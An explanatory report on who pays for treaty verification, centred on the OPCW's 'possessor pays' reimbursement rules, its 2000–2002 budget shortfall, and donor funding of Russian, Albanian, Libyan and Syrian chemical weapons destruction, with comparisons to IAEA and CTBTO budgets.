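# Who pays for treaty verification: how inspection regimes divide their costs

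## What verification costs and who can be made to pay

Verification means checking whether states keep an agreement. States declare what they hold, inspectors visit the declared sites, instruments keep a record between visits, and analysts look for contradictions. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons combine these methods in different ways. They also differ widely in who pays: the state under inspection, all the member states, a few voluntary donors, or sometimes the owner of the plant. The same question is unsettled for proposals to inspect the data centres used to train and run AI systems, for which no inspection treaty yet exists.

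### One inspection, many bills

A routine visit to a chemical plant by a small international team involves many costs. The inspectors draw salaries all year, not only for their days on site, and their training has to be paid for. They need flights, hotels and daily allowances. Their organisation has to buy, calibrate and ship their analytical equipment, and a laboratory has to analyse any samples they take away. Other staff at headquarters plan the visit and read the report.

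Some costs do not appear in the inspectorate's accounts. The host government issues visas and provides escorts and interpreters. The plant's managers retrieve records, show the team around, protect their trade secrets and may have to delay production during the inspection.

These items sort into four kinds of cost, which behave very differently when a visit falls through.

| Kind of cost | In a plant inspection | After a cancellation |
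|---|---|---|
| Standing: continues whether or not an inspection takes place | Salaries, training, planning staff, headquarters | Continues in full |
| Marginal: the extra cost of one more inspection | Flights, allowances, freight, analysis of that visit's samples | Mostly saved, apart from bookings without a refund |
| Capital: things that last for years | Analysers, protective gear, laboratory buildings, data systems | Already spent, and the equipment ages anyway |
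| Compliance: what the inspected side spends on its own account | Escorts, interpreters, plant staff time, lost production | Partly saved; the preparation is wasted |

The budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the worldwide ban on those weapons, gives a rough idea of how large the standing part of verification costs is. In its budget decision for 2026–2027, the OPCW (2025) allotted €33.2 million to verification in 2026 and approved 210 inspections of industrial sites, or about €158,000 per inspection. That overstates the cost of a visit, because the same money covers other verification work too. For 2027 the figures are €34.2 million and 241 inspections, so 31 more inspections come with about €963,000 more money, or some €31,000 each. This figure is also crude, because part of the rise may reflect higher pay and prices, and savings elsewhere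 may offset some of the added cost. Still, the fivefold gap is hard to explain unless most of the money goes on staff and facilities that the OPCW maintains regardless of the number of inspections.

India drew a similar conclusion. In its statement on the draft budget, *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters*, India regretted the drop to 210 inspections and argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 without a budget increase.

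An inspectorate that cancels a visit saves less than the average cost of a visit, because it still has to pay its inspectors' salaries. When a state pays by the visit and is charged only the marginal cost, someone else has to pay those salaries. If the state's fee includes a share of salaries and the visit is cancelled, another payer has to cover that share unless the rules charge for cancellations.

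### Who might pay

The inspected state is the obvious candidate to pay. Under a "possessor pays" rule, a state that holds the controlled item pays for its verification, as chemical weapons possessors do when they reimburse the OPCW. The United States paid about €3.5 million in such reimbursements in fiscal year 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021).

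Under collective funding, all members of a treaty body share the cost of inspections, whether or not inspectors visit them. The OPCW funds its industry inspections this way, so a member with hardly any chemical industry still helps pay for the 210 visits of 2026.

A state can also pay to inspect another state. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, each government employed its own inspectors and flew them to the other's territory. A related arrangement would charge the state that requests a special inspection, which might discourage both frivolous requests and some serious ones.

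Donors pay for some of what the ordinary budget does not cover. Britain has given £3.5 million to the OPCW's trust fund for Syria since the Assad government fell in December 2024, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

A host state is the state where an inspection takes place or a monitoring station stands, whether or not it is under suspicion. A country with one of the nuclear test ban's auxiliary seismic stations pays to run it, though the station detects explosions far beyond the country's borders. In an on-site inspection, the same government is usually both inspected state and host, and it may have to pay for both the inspectors and its own escorts.

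A private company whose plant receives OPCW inspectors gives up its engineers' time and perhaps some output, and it bears the loss unless its government chooses to compensate it.

### Three treaty bodies

Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from three organisations. One is the OPCW, which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention has 193 parties and obliges them to destroy any chemical weapons they have and make no more. Members declare their weapons, production facilities and relevant industrial activity. Inspectors check the declarations on site, and can also use monitoring instruments at storage and destruction sites. All *declared* stockpiles have now been destroyed, as the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) notes, though undeclared weapons have since been found in Syria. The OPCW's 2026 budget is €82.9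 million. Of this, €47.5 million goes to international cooperation, administration and other costs, and the rest to verification and two special funds. With the declared stockpiles destroyed, the OPCW expects only about €248,000 in reimbursements from inspected possessors in 2026, or 0.3 percent of the total budget.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, applies safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Its inspectors audit the records of nuclear facilities, measure material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency has 180 member states and also does other work, from cancer care to reactor safety, so its total budget overstates what it spends on verification. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4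 million is for nuclear verification. That is about five times what the OPCW spends under the same heading.

The third body, the CTBTO, prepares the verification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It depends less on visits than the other two bodies and relies mainly on the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. A data centre in Vienna analyses the stations' data. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but states can request them only once it enters into force, which still requires nine particular states to ratify it. The CTBTO (2026) reports nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of roughly €120 million. Its members have been paying for this work for years, although the treaty does not yet legally bind them.

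### How the budgets work

All three bodies are funded mainly by assessed contributions, the compulsory shares of a body's budget that members owe under an agreed scale. These contributions finance most of the regular budget, the annual or two-year budget that the members approve. At the OPCW, members pay according to the United Nations scale, adjusted for the difference in membership (OPCW, 2025). The United States pays 22 percent.

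Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary payments outside the regular budget, often for a purpose the donor specifies. The European Union, for example, has given the CTBTO more than €36 million since 2006, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

The IAEA and the OPCW differ in what they use voluntary contributions to fund. The IAEA's plans for 2026 include activities worth €187.6 million that its regular budget does not cover and for which it hopes to find donors. These activities do not include inspections. Mayhew and Kirsten explain in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* that the agency must fund safeguards inspections from the regular budget, while donors may support research and training. The OPCW's members decided that voluntary contributions should be the primary source of money for the Syria mission, but in the same decision they called for moving core activities into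 the regular budget where practicable.

Governments that pay assessed contributions like to cap them. For 2026–2027, the IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth, which lets the budget rise only with inflation. The member states settled instead on zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget flat in cash terms, so inflation reduces its real value each year. The difference is 3.8 percent a year. That comes to about €17 million in the first year and twice that in the second, because the second missing increase comes on top of the first, for a total of €51 million.

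A budget also buys less when it grows more slowly than prices. Mayhew and Kirsten report that the IAEA needed a budget increase of 11.6 percent in 2023 to keep up with prices, but received 6.6 percent.

Zero nominal growth is not always permanent either. The Congressional Research Service described the OPCW as following that policy in 2021, when its regular budget was €71.7 million. The 2026 figure, excluding the special funds, is €80.7 million, so the members evidently allow increases at times. The CTBTO is under zero nominal growth for 2026–2027, and the EEAS has voiced concern about the effect on the upkeep of the monitoring stations.

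These caps constrain an inspectorate more than many other organisations because so much of its spending is fixed. At the IAEA, the Director General set a ceiling of 75 percent on the share of the regular budget that can go to staff. When prices rise and the budget does not, the easiest things to cut are travel, equipment and replacement parts, which inspectors need to carry out inspections.

Some IAEA members do not pay their share of the approved budget on time, even though a member more than two years behind can lose its vote. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, on the agency's accounts for 2025, puts unpaid regular budget contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the year's assessment. At the end of 2021 the figure was €81.2 million.

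Late contributions can make the OPCW look as if it has money to spare. Money that arrives after the year ends can't fund that year's work, so it appears in the accounts as a "cash surplus". The surplus for 2023 was €3.4 million, and the members put about half of it into cybersecurity and the protection of the headquarters building.

### Paying, bearing the cost and controlling the work

The party that first pays for an inspection is often not the one that finally bears the cost, and neither necessarily controls the inspectors. When the OPCW inspects a state that possesses chemical weapons, it pays the salaries and fares from all members' contributions, and the state reimburses it afterwards. Some possessor states are behind on these reimbursements, so the other members are in effect lending them the money until they pay.

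Whoever pays first can pass the cost on to others. Congress appropriates the money for the US reimbursement, so American taxpayers bear it. A chemical company that loses a day's production may pass the loss on to its customers, or its shareholders may absorb it. Budget documents reliably record the first payment but hardly ever show who finally bears the cost.

A state's formal say over an inspection regime depends on its membership, not on how much it pays. At the OPCW, the Conference of the States Parties approves the budget, and with it the number of industry inspections, by a two-thirds majority. Each member has one vote, even if it pays 22 percent of the contributions. Some states that have not signed the CTBTO's treaty host monitoring stations, or will. According to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, they may attend the relevant technical meetings as observers but have no part in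 decisions. Donors have a more direct say over their own gifts. Mayhew and Kirsten note that when national support programmes give the IAEA money for safeguards, they usually earmark it for specific activities.

A member can try to get the same kind of say over its compulsory contribution by withholding part of it, as Russia openly does. In *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman said that Russia and several partners would keep withholding the part that funds the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which seeks to establish who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. She also said that every member is obliged to pay the regular contribution. Withholding is a rather blunt way to stop the team, because contributions go into a shared budget. The shortfall affects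 the whole budget, and the other members can keep the team going if they want to.

A large enough shortfall in contributions stops work that nobody had objected to. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that about €20 million of the year's contributions, a quarter of the budget, had not arrived, and that she had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) cites an outside expert who said that the United States, the largest payer, had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million by October. If it had paid nothing more by late November, its debt made up about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already used up its €8 million reserve.

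The American arrears did more to interrupt the OPCW's work than Russia's targeted withholding had done, although no public statement ties them to a complaint about any particular inspection. The planned pause extended to deployments in Syria that voluntary contributions partly fund, because donors can pay for a mission only while others fund the organisation that carries it out.

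## Chemical weapons possessors reimburse the cost of inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out its "possessor pays" rule in two places. Article IV, paragraph 16 obliges a state with chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and to "meet the costs of verification of storage and destruction". Article V, paragraph 19 applies the same rule to factories that once made the weapons. Both paragraphs appear in the OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (1997), the organisation's first budget decision.

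A state that has just a disused chemical weapons factory must also reimburse inspection costs. Only India, Russia, South Korea and the United States declared stockpiles at the outset, but Kelle (2001), in *Implementation on a Low Flame*, counted eleven states that had to pay, including France, Britain, Japan and Iran. Syria later became the main exception, with other states largely funding its disarmament.

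Under the convention, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can excuse a possessor from paying for inspections. It can also scale back OPCW inspections where states already inspect each other under a separate agreement, and all members then pay for the OPCW's remaining checks. In 1997 the OPCW expected to keep six inspectors at a destruction plant under such an arrangement, instead of the usual 14.

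Neither article defines "the costs of verification", so the members had to decide how much of the OPCW's spending a possessor would reimburse. They argued longest about the inspectors' pay.

### What counts as an inspector's salary

At their first conference, in May 1997, the members agreed on a list of costs that possessors would bear that year. It included flights, daily allowances, freight, interpreters, lodging, monitoring instruments, the analysis of samples on site, and inspectors' salaries while they travelled and worked in the country. The members put off a decision on headquarters work (planning visits, writing reports), buying and replacing equipment, and recruiting and training inspectors. They added that the list set no precedent for later budgets.

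Russia had not yet joined the convention and took no part in that agreement. Kelle (2007) writes in *From Paper to Reality* that the big possessors wanted to minimize the reimbursable costs, and that the stopgap members negotiated in December 1997 left more room for interpretation than the original text. Other members worried that Russia would take it to mean possessors owed nothing for salaries.

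That position dated back to the negotiations on the convention. In August 1988 the Soviet representative, Nazarkin, divided the future organisation's budget into administrative expenses, such as personnel and meetings, and operational expenses, which covered systematic inspection on a particular state's territory. If possessors owe only operational expenses, and inspectors' salaries count as personnel, then a possessor pays for the inspectors' flights and hotels, while all members pay their salaries.

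An inspector's salary is a standing cost, but the OPCW would have needed far fewer inspectors without the weapons sites. In the OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (2000), which covers spending in 2001, weapons storage sites, destruction plants and former production plants account for about 82 percent of the inspectors' salary costs.

Once it was clear that possessors would pay part of inspectors' salaries, states argued over how to calculate the daily rate. The OPCW has to divide the annual salary by a number of days, and a smaller number gives a higher rate. Some proposals used actual working days, or working days less holidays. Kelle reports that the larger possessors refused all of these proposals. In September 1998 the Executive Council settled on 365, which includes days when inspectors don't work.

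### How the OPCW works out the bill

The members made the compromise permanent in November 1998, in the OPCW's *Costs of Verification Under Articles IV and V* (decision C-III/DEC.8). To set the price of an inspector-day, the OPCW averages the annual base salaries of a standard team of seven (a team leader, five inspectors in two lower grades, and an assistant) and divides the result by 365. For professional staff, base salary means net pay plus an adjustment for the local cost of living. The OPCW charges the same daily price for everyone on an inspection team, whatever their actual grade.

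The OPCW then counts the inspector-days, including the team's days at the site, its travel days and a fixed allowance for office work. For a storage site or a former production plant, the allowance covers two inspectors for three days of planning and two days of report writing, or 10 inspector-days. For a destruction plant, the planning period is a day shorter, so the allowance is 8. The members agreed not to consider the other costs they had left open in 1997, so possessors were not charged for training, equipment purchases or the rest of the headquarters work.

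An illustrative example shows how much depends on the divisor. Suppose that seven people spend five days at a storage site. That is 35 inspector-days, or 45 with planning and reporting. Suppose also that the average base salary is €100,000, a round number chosen for convenience, and leave travel days aside. With a divisor of 365, the bill for salaries is:

45 × €100,000 ÷ 365 ≈ €12,300

Nobody works 365 days a year, though. In its 2001 budget the OPCW counted 261 working days, before subtracting nine official holidays and leave. If leave and sickness take another 32 days, 220 remain, and the bill becomes:

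45 × €100,000 ÷ 220 ≈ €20,500

The difference is about €8,100, or 40 percent of the larger bill. The OPCW still owes the inspectors that money, so it pays them from the regular budget, to which all members contribute. The possessor pays back a little of it through its own contribution. The United States, with a 22 percent share of contributions, would save €8,100 on a visit to one of its own storage sites and pay back about €1,800. A possessor with a 1 percent share would pay back €81.

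Actual bills in those years were lower because salaries were lower. The average rate in 2001 was €174 per inspector-day, so a possessor would have paid about €7,800 for the 45 days.

Most of the cost came from the destruction plants, where the OPCW kept inspectors on site for as long as the plant was running. Teams stayed for six weeks, and the OPCW replaced half of each team at a time. If seven inspectors arrive for 42 days, the OPCW bills 294 inspector-days on site and 8 for planning and reporting. At €174 per inspector-day, the bill is about €52,500. The allowance for planning and reporting is less than 3 percent of this bill, compared with 22 percent for the short storage visit, so possessors conceded little by agreeing to it.

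### How much of the cost possessors paid

The table uses the OPCW's 2001 budget to compare what it expected to spend on inspecting weapons sites with what it expected to get back. The totals cover storage sites, destruction plants and former production plants. They leave out the cost of headquarters staff who processed declarations and planned the inspections.

| Item, 2001 budget | Cost to the OPCW (€ thousand) | Expected reimbursement (€ thousand) | Share recovered |
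|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' salaries and benefits | 15,003 | 2,493 | 17% |
| Daily allowances | 1,005 | 1,005 | 100% |
| Travel | 384 | 384 | 100% |
| Freight | 114 | 114 | 100% |
| Interpreters and paramedics | 227 | 2 | 1% |
| Total (rounded) | 16,732 | 3,997 | 24% |

Possessors were due to pay for the trips in full and for about a sixth of the staff. This split is much closer to the Soviet position of 1988 than the wording of Article IV would suggest. The OPCW estimated that some possessors would provide another €1.2 million in kind, for instance by lodging, feeding and transporting inspectors. Even so, the other members covered most of the cost of inspecting the stockpiles.

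The divisor explains little of the shortfall. If the OPCW had divided by 220 instead of 365, it would have expected about €4.1 million for salaries instead of €2.5 million, and would still have recovered only 28 percent of the cost. Two other features of the formula mattered more. The bill covered base salary but not benefits such as pension contributions, medical insurance and education grants, which on a rough calculation made up 30 percent of the cost of employing an inspector. The OPCW also billed only for days connected with a mission. At €174 a day, €2.5 million covers about 14,300 inspector-days. The €15 million in the table paid for about 166 inspectors, so each had about 86 billable days in the year.

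Of the €12.5 million in staff costs that the OPCW did not expect to recover, roughly €4.5 million was for benefits, €6.4 million was for working time that it could not bill to anyone, and €1.6 million was due to the divisor. Part of the unbilled time was spare capacity. The OPCW had posts for 203 inspectors but estimated that the missions planned for 2001 required 138. The rest could help at headquarters and were available for urgent work, such as investigating a chemical attack. An inspectorate needs some people in reserve, but under this formula a possessor paid for inspectors only when they were working on its sites.

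Kelle calls the sums in dispute almost negligible compared with the overall effort of destroying the weapons. That is fair for the possessors, but the €4 million in the table was nearly 7 percent of the OPCW's 2001 budget, and the 2000 budget had assumed twice that amount.

### The shortfall of 2000–2002

The OPCW's budget for 2000 included NLG 17.9 million in expected reimbursements (about €8.1 million, as the organisation still budgeted in Dutch guilders). The Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, had expected only NLG 12.1 million. The Director-General, José Bustani, explained the increase in a briefing to members in January 2001 (OPCW, 2001). The members adopted the budget in July 1999 with the Secretariat's estimate, and their delegations then raised the estimate in a correction that August. They left total spending unchanged, so they could lower their own contributions by the NLG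 5.8 million they had added to the expected income.

The actual shortfall was larger, probably around NLG 10 million, because possessors were destroying their weapons more slowly than planned. The OPCW also carried out fewer inspections, but this did not reduce its costs by the same amount. Bustani said that about two thirds of the expected reimbursements were for inspectors' salaries, which the OPCW had to pay anyway. The share was 58 percent in the OPCW's own breakdown for 2000. If the NLG 10 million shortfall had the same composition, about NLG 6 million of it was not offset by lower costs.

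So the OPCW recovered only a small part of the payroll through the formula, and it had already committed that money. In its first few years it could absorb such gaps because it was still building up its staff and underspent its budgets. In 2000 it spent its whole budget for the first time.

Possessors also paid late. At the end of 2000 they owed NLG 17.5 million for inspections going back to 1997, of which the OPCW had invoiced NLG 13.5 million. Some delay was unavoidable, because the OPCW sent invoices only after it had collected the receipts for a visit. Kelle points out that even a state that paid each invoice at once would have paid too late for the year's budget. By the spring of 2001, six of the eleven states had paid in full. The United States and Russia owed more than 80 percent of the remainder.

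The audit office of the US Congress compared what the OPCW had expected, billed and received. These are the figures in the GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), in millions of 2001 dollars:

| Year | Expected | Invoiced | Collected since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 2001 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 12.1 |
| Total | 23.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

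By the end of 2001, the OPCW had invoiced less than two thirds of what it had expected and collected 80 percent of what it had invoiced. Over the whole period, forecasting was a larger problem than late payment, which was worst at the beginning, when the OPCW had received 4 percent of what it had billed. The forecasts were probably even further off than the table suggests, because the $5.1 million for 2000 seems to correspond to the Secretariat's original NLG 12.1 million, not the figure that members replaced it with. The GAO could not verify the data independently, and its figures imply a smaller unpaid debt at the end of 2000 than Bustani reported.

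The forecasts were poor because the OPCW based them on the possessors' own destruction plans. The US State Department told the GAO that these plans had collectively overstated destruction, and so the need for monitoring, by 30 percent or more. State Department officials said the United States and Russia paid late because both had trouble finding a source of funds and getting the money appropriated. The Secretariat added to the delays by sending invoices late and sometimes with errors, and possessors withheld payment until it corrected the errors.

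By January 2001 the OPCW had a little over NLG 20 million in the bank and was spending 11 million a month. Bustani froze nearly all recruitment, cancelled courses and cut industry inspections from four a week to two. Industry inspections were easy to cut because the OPCW loses no reimbursement when it cancels one, whereas it has to keep inspectors on site at a working destruction plant.

The GAO found that the OPCW carried out 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001. It completed 75 of 132 (57 percent) at industrial sites, which leaves 125 of 161 (78 percent) at sites connected with chemical weapons. Some of the missed inspections at weapons sites must have been due to delays in destruction rather than a lack of money. Late and missing payments for weapons inspections helped reduce inspections of ordinary chemical plants, mostly in countries that owed the OPCW nothing for inspections.

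Reimbursements were only one cause, and their importance varied from year to year. In 2000 they were the main problem, with a shortfall of about NLG 10 million compared with NLG 2.6 million in unpaid assessed contributions. Unpaid contributions were also a fairly small item in the GAO's accounts. Thirty members were at least two years behind but together owed less than $1 million, which the OPCW continued to budget as income.

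In 2001 underestimated staff costs contributed more to the expected shortfall than late reimbursements did. Bustani expected a gap of at least €6 million from pay rises, exchange rates and an unrealistic assumption about vacancies. Members had assumed, against the Secretariat's advice, that the OPCW would leave the equivalent of 53 professional posts empty for six months. Late reimbursements could widen the gap to about €9 million, or 15 percent of the €60.3 million budget, and would then account for perhaps a third of it. The 2002 budget again underestimated staff costs, by about $1.8 million. By June 2002 the OPCW faced a possible deficit of $5.2 million and had carried out 90 of 264 planned inspections.

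Accounts differ on who was to blame for the shortfall. Bustani blamed the members, telling them that they had "willed it so". The GAO put more weight on the Secretariat's weak budgeting. The United States, which owed most of the unpaid reimbursements by 2002, complained of mismanagement before members voted to remove Bustani that April. The members had adopted an income estimate against the Secretariat's advice, and they conceded in the next budget that it was too high. But the OPCW's own financial advisory body concluded that the Secretariat had known about the shortfall in 2000 and should have spent less.

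### Charging all members first and refunding them later

Bustani wanted to take the reimbursements out of the budget. Members' assessed contributions would cover the whole budget, including inspections of weapons sites. When possessors paid their bills, the money would go into a separate account, and the OPCW would periodically refund it to members.

If the OPCW had charged members for the whole budget in 2000, the missing NLG 10 million would have reduced their later refund instead of leaving the organisation short of money that year. This would have helped less in 2001, because it would not have corrected the underestimated salaries that made up about two thirds of the expected gap. It also would not have made members pay their own contributions on time. When Bustani spoke, only 28 of the 141 members were up to date for 2001, and together they accounted for 10.8 percent of the contributions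 due.

The proposal would also have required the members to pay more at the start of the year, about €4 million or 7 percent more in 2001, and to wait for the possessors to pay before getting anything back. The members would have been lending the possessors the money openly, whereas the OPCW had been lending it from its cash reserves. If a possessor never paid, the members would have borne the loss. They were unlikely to find this attractive, since they had just raised an income estimate in order to pay less.

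Kelle describes the smaller measures that member states chose in May 2001. They rejected the supplementary budget that Bustani had also requested. To cover the €3.6 million deficit from 2000, they used the 1999 surplus, which the OPCW would normally have returned to them. They allowed the Secretariat to draw on the Working Capital Fund, the OPCW's cash reserve, if it ran short again, and called for voluntary contributions. They also released the interest on two special accounts, which came to only €61,350 according to the OPCW's *Audited Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2002). They referred the question of how to handle reimbursements to the Executive Council, which then had 38 unresolved issues.

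The immediate crisis eased. The audited accounts show that the OPCW spent €3.7 million less than its income in 2001, after spending €4.6 million more than its income in 2000. (The accounts count contributions as income when they are due, so the 2001 surplus was not all cash.) Possessors' unpaid reimbursements fell from about €7.9 million at the end of 2000 to €2.9 million at the end of 2001. But the OPCW had balanced its books partly by not carrying out a third of the planned inspections.

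By 2002 the Secretariat was adjusting its budgeting to the existing system. The GAO reports that it had begun to cut its income estimates, which were based on possessors' destruction plans, by 30 percent, and to count invoices from the last two months of a year as income for the next. Members were considering whether to let it use the Working Capital Fund for inspection costs, and the United States was considering paying the salary part of its bill in advance. Advance payment would address the same weakness as Bustani's proposal, because the money would arrive in time for the OPCW to pay salaries, which are due on a fixed schedule. Possessors would still bear the cost, but each would have to agree to pay in advance.

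The separation of accounts that Bustani requested is not in force today. The OPCW's 2026–2027 budget still lists reimbursements among the income that finances the year's spending. Members have partly met another of his requests, to raise the Working Capital Fund from a twelfth of the annual budget to a sixth. The current target of €8–9 million is about a tenth.

### After the last declared stockpile

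Bustani expected reimbursements to grow to about 15 percent of the budget once Russia began destroying its weapons on a large scale. Instead, they have almost disappeared because the possessors finished destroying their weapons. The United States, which had reimbursed about €3.5 million in fiscal year 2018, destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. The OPCW's income from reimbursements was €1.7 million that year and €0.1 million in 2024. The OPCW budgeted €247,835 for 2026 and expects €187,155 in 2027.

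When inspections of weapons sites end, the OPCW no longer pays for the flights and hotels that possessors used to reimburse in full, but it also loses their contribution to salaries. Reimbursements have fallen from €1.7 million to about €250,000 a year. If salaries still made up about 60 percent of them, as in the 2001 budget, the OPCW has lost about €0.9 million a year towards its payroll. Unless it has cut posts to match, the other members have to make up the difference or accept less work from the same staff.

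The rise from 210 industry inspections in 2026 to 241 in 2027 comes with an extra €963,000, which is close to the lost salary money. This may be a coincidence, because the budget decision does not link the two and members could have replaced the lost income in 2026.

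## When other states pay for chemical disarmament

A state that has to get rid of chemical weapons faces a large cost for destruction and a small one for verification. The destruction cost covers the plant and its workers, the roads and power lines that serve it, and the treatment of toxic waste. Evans (1997), in *Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*, cites a 1996 estimate that verification, including inspections of storage sites and former factories, would make up 9 percent of the cost of chemical disarmament in Russia. The OPCW actually charged much less. It expected €4 million from all possessors together in 2001.

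So a possessor short of money struggles to pay for destruction before it struggles to pay for inspection. In Russia, donors helped pay for destruction and left the inspection costs to Russia and, through the regular budget, to all OPCW members. In Syria, the OPCW asked donors to pay for both.

### Russia

Russia declared 40,000 metric tons of chemical agent, the world's largest stockpile, when its economy was in poor shape. It had to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous weapons by April 2000 but missed the deadline. According to Kelle, Russia argued that economic difficulties had delayed construction of its destruction plants.

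The United States had agreed in 1992 to help, with money from Cooperative Threat Reduction, a Defense Department programme for securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons. All the American money for destroying the stockpile went to one plant, at Shchuch'ye in the Urals, intended for small munitions filled with nerve agent, which held about 14 percent of the stockpile. Other donors worked through the Global Partnership, a ten-year, $20 billion programme that the G8 group of large economies had launched in 2002 (G8, 2010). It also paid to dismantle nuclear submarines. The table shows what donors had committed to chemical weapons destruction by April 2006, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006).

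| Donor | Committed ($ million) | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,039 | Most of the Shchuch'ye plant |
| Italy | 440 | Pochep plant; gas pipeline at Shchuch'ye |
| Germany | 234 | Equipment for the Gorny and Kambarka plants |
| United Kingdom | 141 | Utilities and equipment at Shchuch'ye and elsewhere |
| Canada | 89 | Railway, utilities and equipment at Shchuch'ye |
| European Union | 14 | Gorny, Kambarka and Shchuch'ye |
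| Twelve others | 31 | Various |
| Total | 1,988 | |

None of the projects listed is an inspection, so Russia still owed the OPCW its share of the verification costs.

These figures are pledges, and some of the money was slow to arrive. Valery Biryukov, a Russian foreign ministry official quoted by the Arms Control Association, complained of "a significant gap" between the aid governments announced and what they provided. The Pochep plant may be an example. Italy had earmarked most of its $440 million for the plant by 2006, but in 2010 the G8 credited Germany and Switzerland with helping to build it and did not mention Italy.

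American money came with conditions. Before the Defense Department could spend it, the Secretary of Defense had to certify that Russia had:

- given full and accurate information about the size of its stockpile;
- committed at least $25 million a year of its own money;
- developed a practical plan for destroying its nerve agents;
- passed a law to destroy all of them at a single site;
- agreed to destroy or convert two former weapons factories;
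- secured a commitment from other countries to pay for infrastructure.

Congress also froze the funding for two years, which delayed the start of construction from March 2001 to March 2003. Kelle notes that Russia revised its destruction plan in 2001, partly to meet these conditions. But the plan Russia adopted in 2005 used five sites for nerve agents, despite the single-site condition, and American-funded construction continued.

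Apart from the freeze, the plant was delayed because the two governments disagreed over which munitions to destroy and how, and because a major Russian subcontractor went bankrupt. From October 2005, the main contractor, the American company Parsons, spent more than $3 million a month on salaries, rent and transport while waiting to award the contract to finish the main destruction building. The estimated cost of the plant rose from about $750 million to more than $1 billion. GAO found that the delays had led Russia to start destroying weapons elsewhere first.

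Germany's smaller contribution produced results sooner. The two plants it supported, Gorny and Kambarka, accounted for everything Russia had destroyed by March 2006, and by 2009 they had finished work on about 19 percent of the stockpile. The American-backed plant at Shchuch'ye opened only in March 2009. The comparison slightly favors Germany, because Gorny and Kambarka handled blister agent stored in bulk, which is easier to destroy than nerve agent inside munitions.

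Russia's own spending grew quickly, from $16 million in 2000 to almost $400 million in 2005, and it planned to spend more than $640 million in 2006. These figures give little sign that foreign money replaced Russian money, as donors might reasonably have feared. The plants at Maradykovsky and Leonidovka relied mostly on Russian funds, with Swiss help for the power lines, according to a 2009 G8 report published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

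Russia destroyed its last declared chemical weapons in September 2017. *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) cites Russian state media reports that the country had spent more than $5 billion by then. If donors delivered everything they committed in the table, foreign aid made up about 28 percent of combined Russian and foreign spending. If the Russian figure already includes that aid, the share was up to 40 percent. Either way, Russia paid for most of its own disarmament, and foreign money mattered most in the early years.

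### Albania and Libya

Albania announced in 2003 that it had found about 16 tons of chemical agent. The United States paid to destroy it through Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme it had not previously used outside the former Soviet Union. Even so, Albania had destroyed only about 20 percent of the agent by the end of 2006 and was going to miss its April 2007 deadline. The OPCW treated this as "technical non-compliance" because Albania expected to finish within months.

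Libya joined the convention in 2004 and declared about 24 tons of agent. By 2007 it had not begun destroying the agent, and its deadline at that time was the end of 2010. After Muammar Gaddafi fell and civil war followed, other countries helped remove Libya's remaining precursors, the chemicals used to make the agents. In 2016 a Danish ship took them to Germany for destruction. The convention made Albania and Libya liable for the costs of verification as well as destruction, so foreign help with destruction did not by itself cancel the OPCW's bill for inspections.

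### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, during a civil war and under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons before deciding who would pay. The Council agreed to consider funding "on an urgent basis" and called on all members able to do so to contribute voluntarily. The Director-General repeated the appeal in *Request from the Director-General to States Parties for Voluntary Contributions* (2013).

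In November Syria's assistant foreign minister, Husamuddin Alla, told the Council that his country could not pay for destruction, verification or inspection. He blamed its economic difficulties and the sanctions against it.

By then the OPCW had raised about €10 million for inspections. Its trust fund for Syria had held just €4 million on 25 October. Firstpost's *OPCW has only one months worth of money for Syrian nuclear disarmament* (2013) reports that OPCW staff believed they had enough people for operations until the end of November. The weapons were chemical, not nuclear as the headline states. The OPCW could start quickly because it already had inspectors on its payroll. Together the OPCW and the United Nations inspected 22 of the 23 declared sites in 2013, according to the United Nations.

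The next stage would cost far more. Nobody could build a destruction plant like Russia's in a war zone, so on 15 November the OPCW decided to have the chemicals destroyed outside Syria. Governments provided many of the necessary ships and facilities in kind. Denmark and Norway sent cargo ships to collect the chemicals, and Italy provided a port for transferring the most dangerous ones to the *Cape Ray*, an American ship equipped to neutralise them at sea. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed the remaining chemicals or treated the waste. A state that lends a ship or a government-owned plant pays for it from its own budget, so the OPCW's trust funds show only part of what other states spent.

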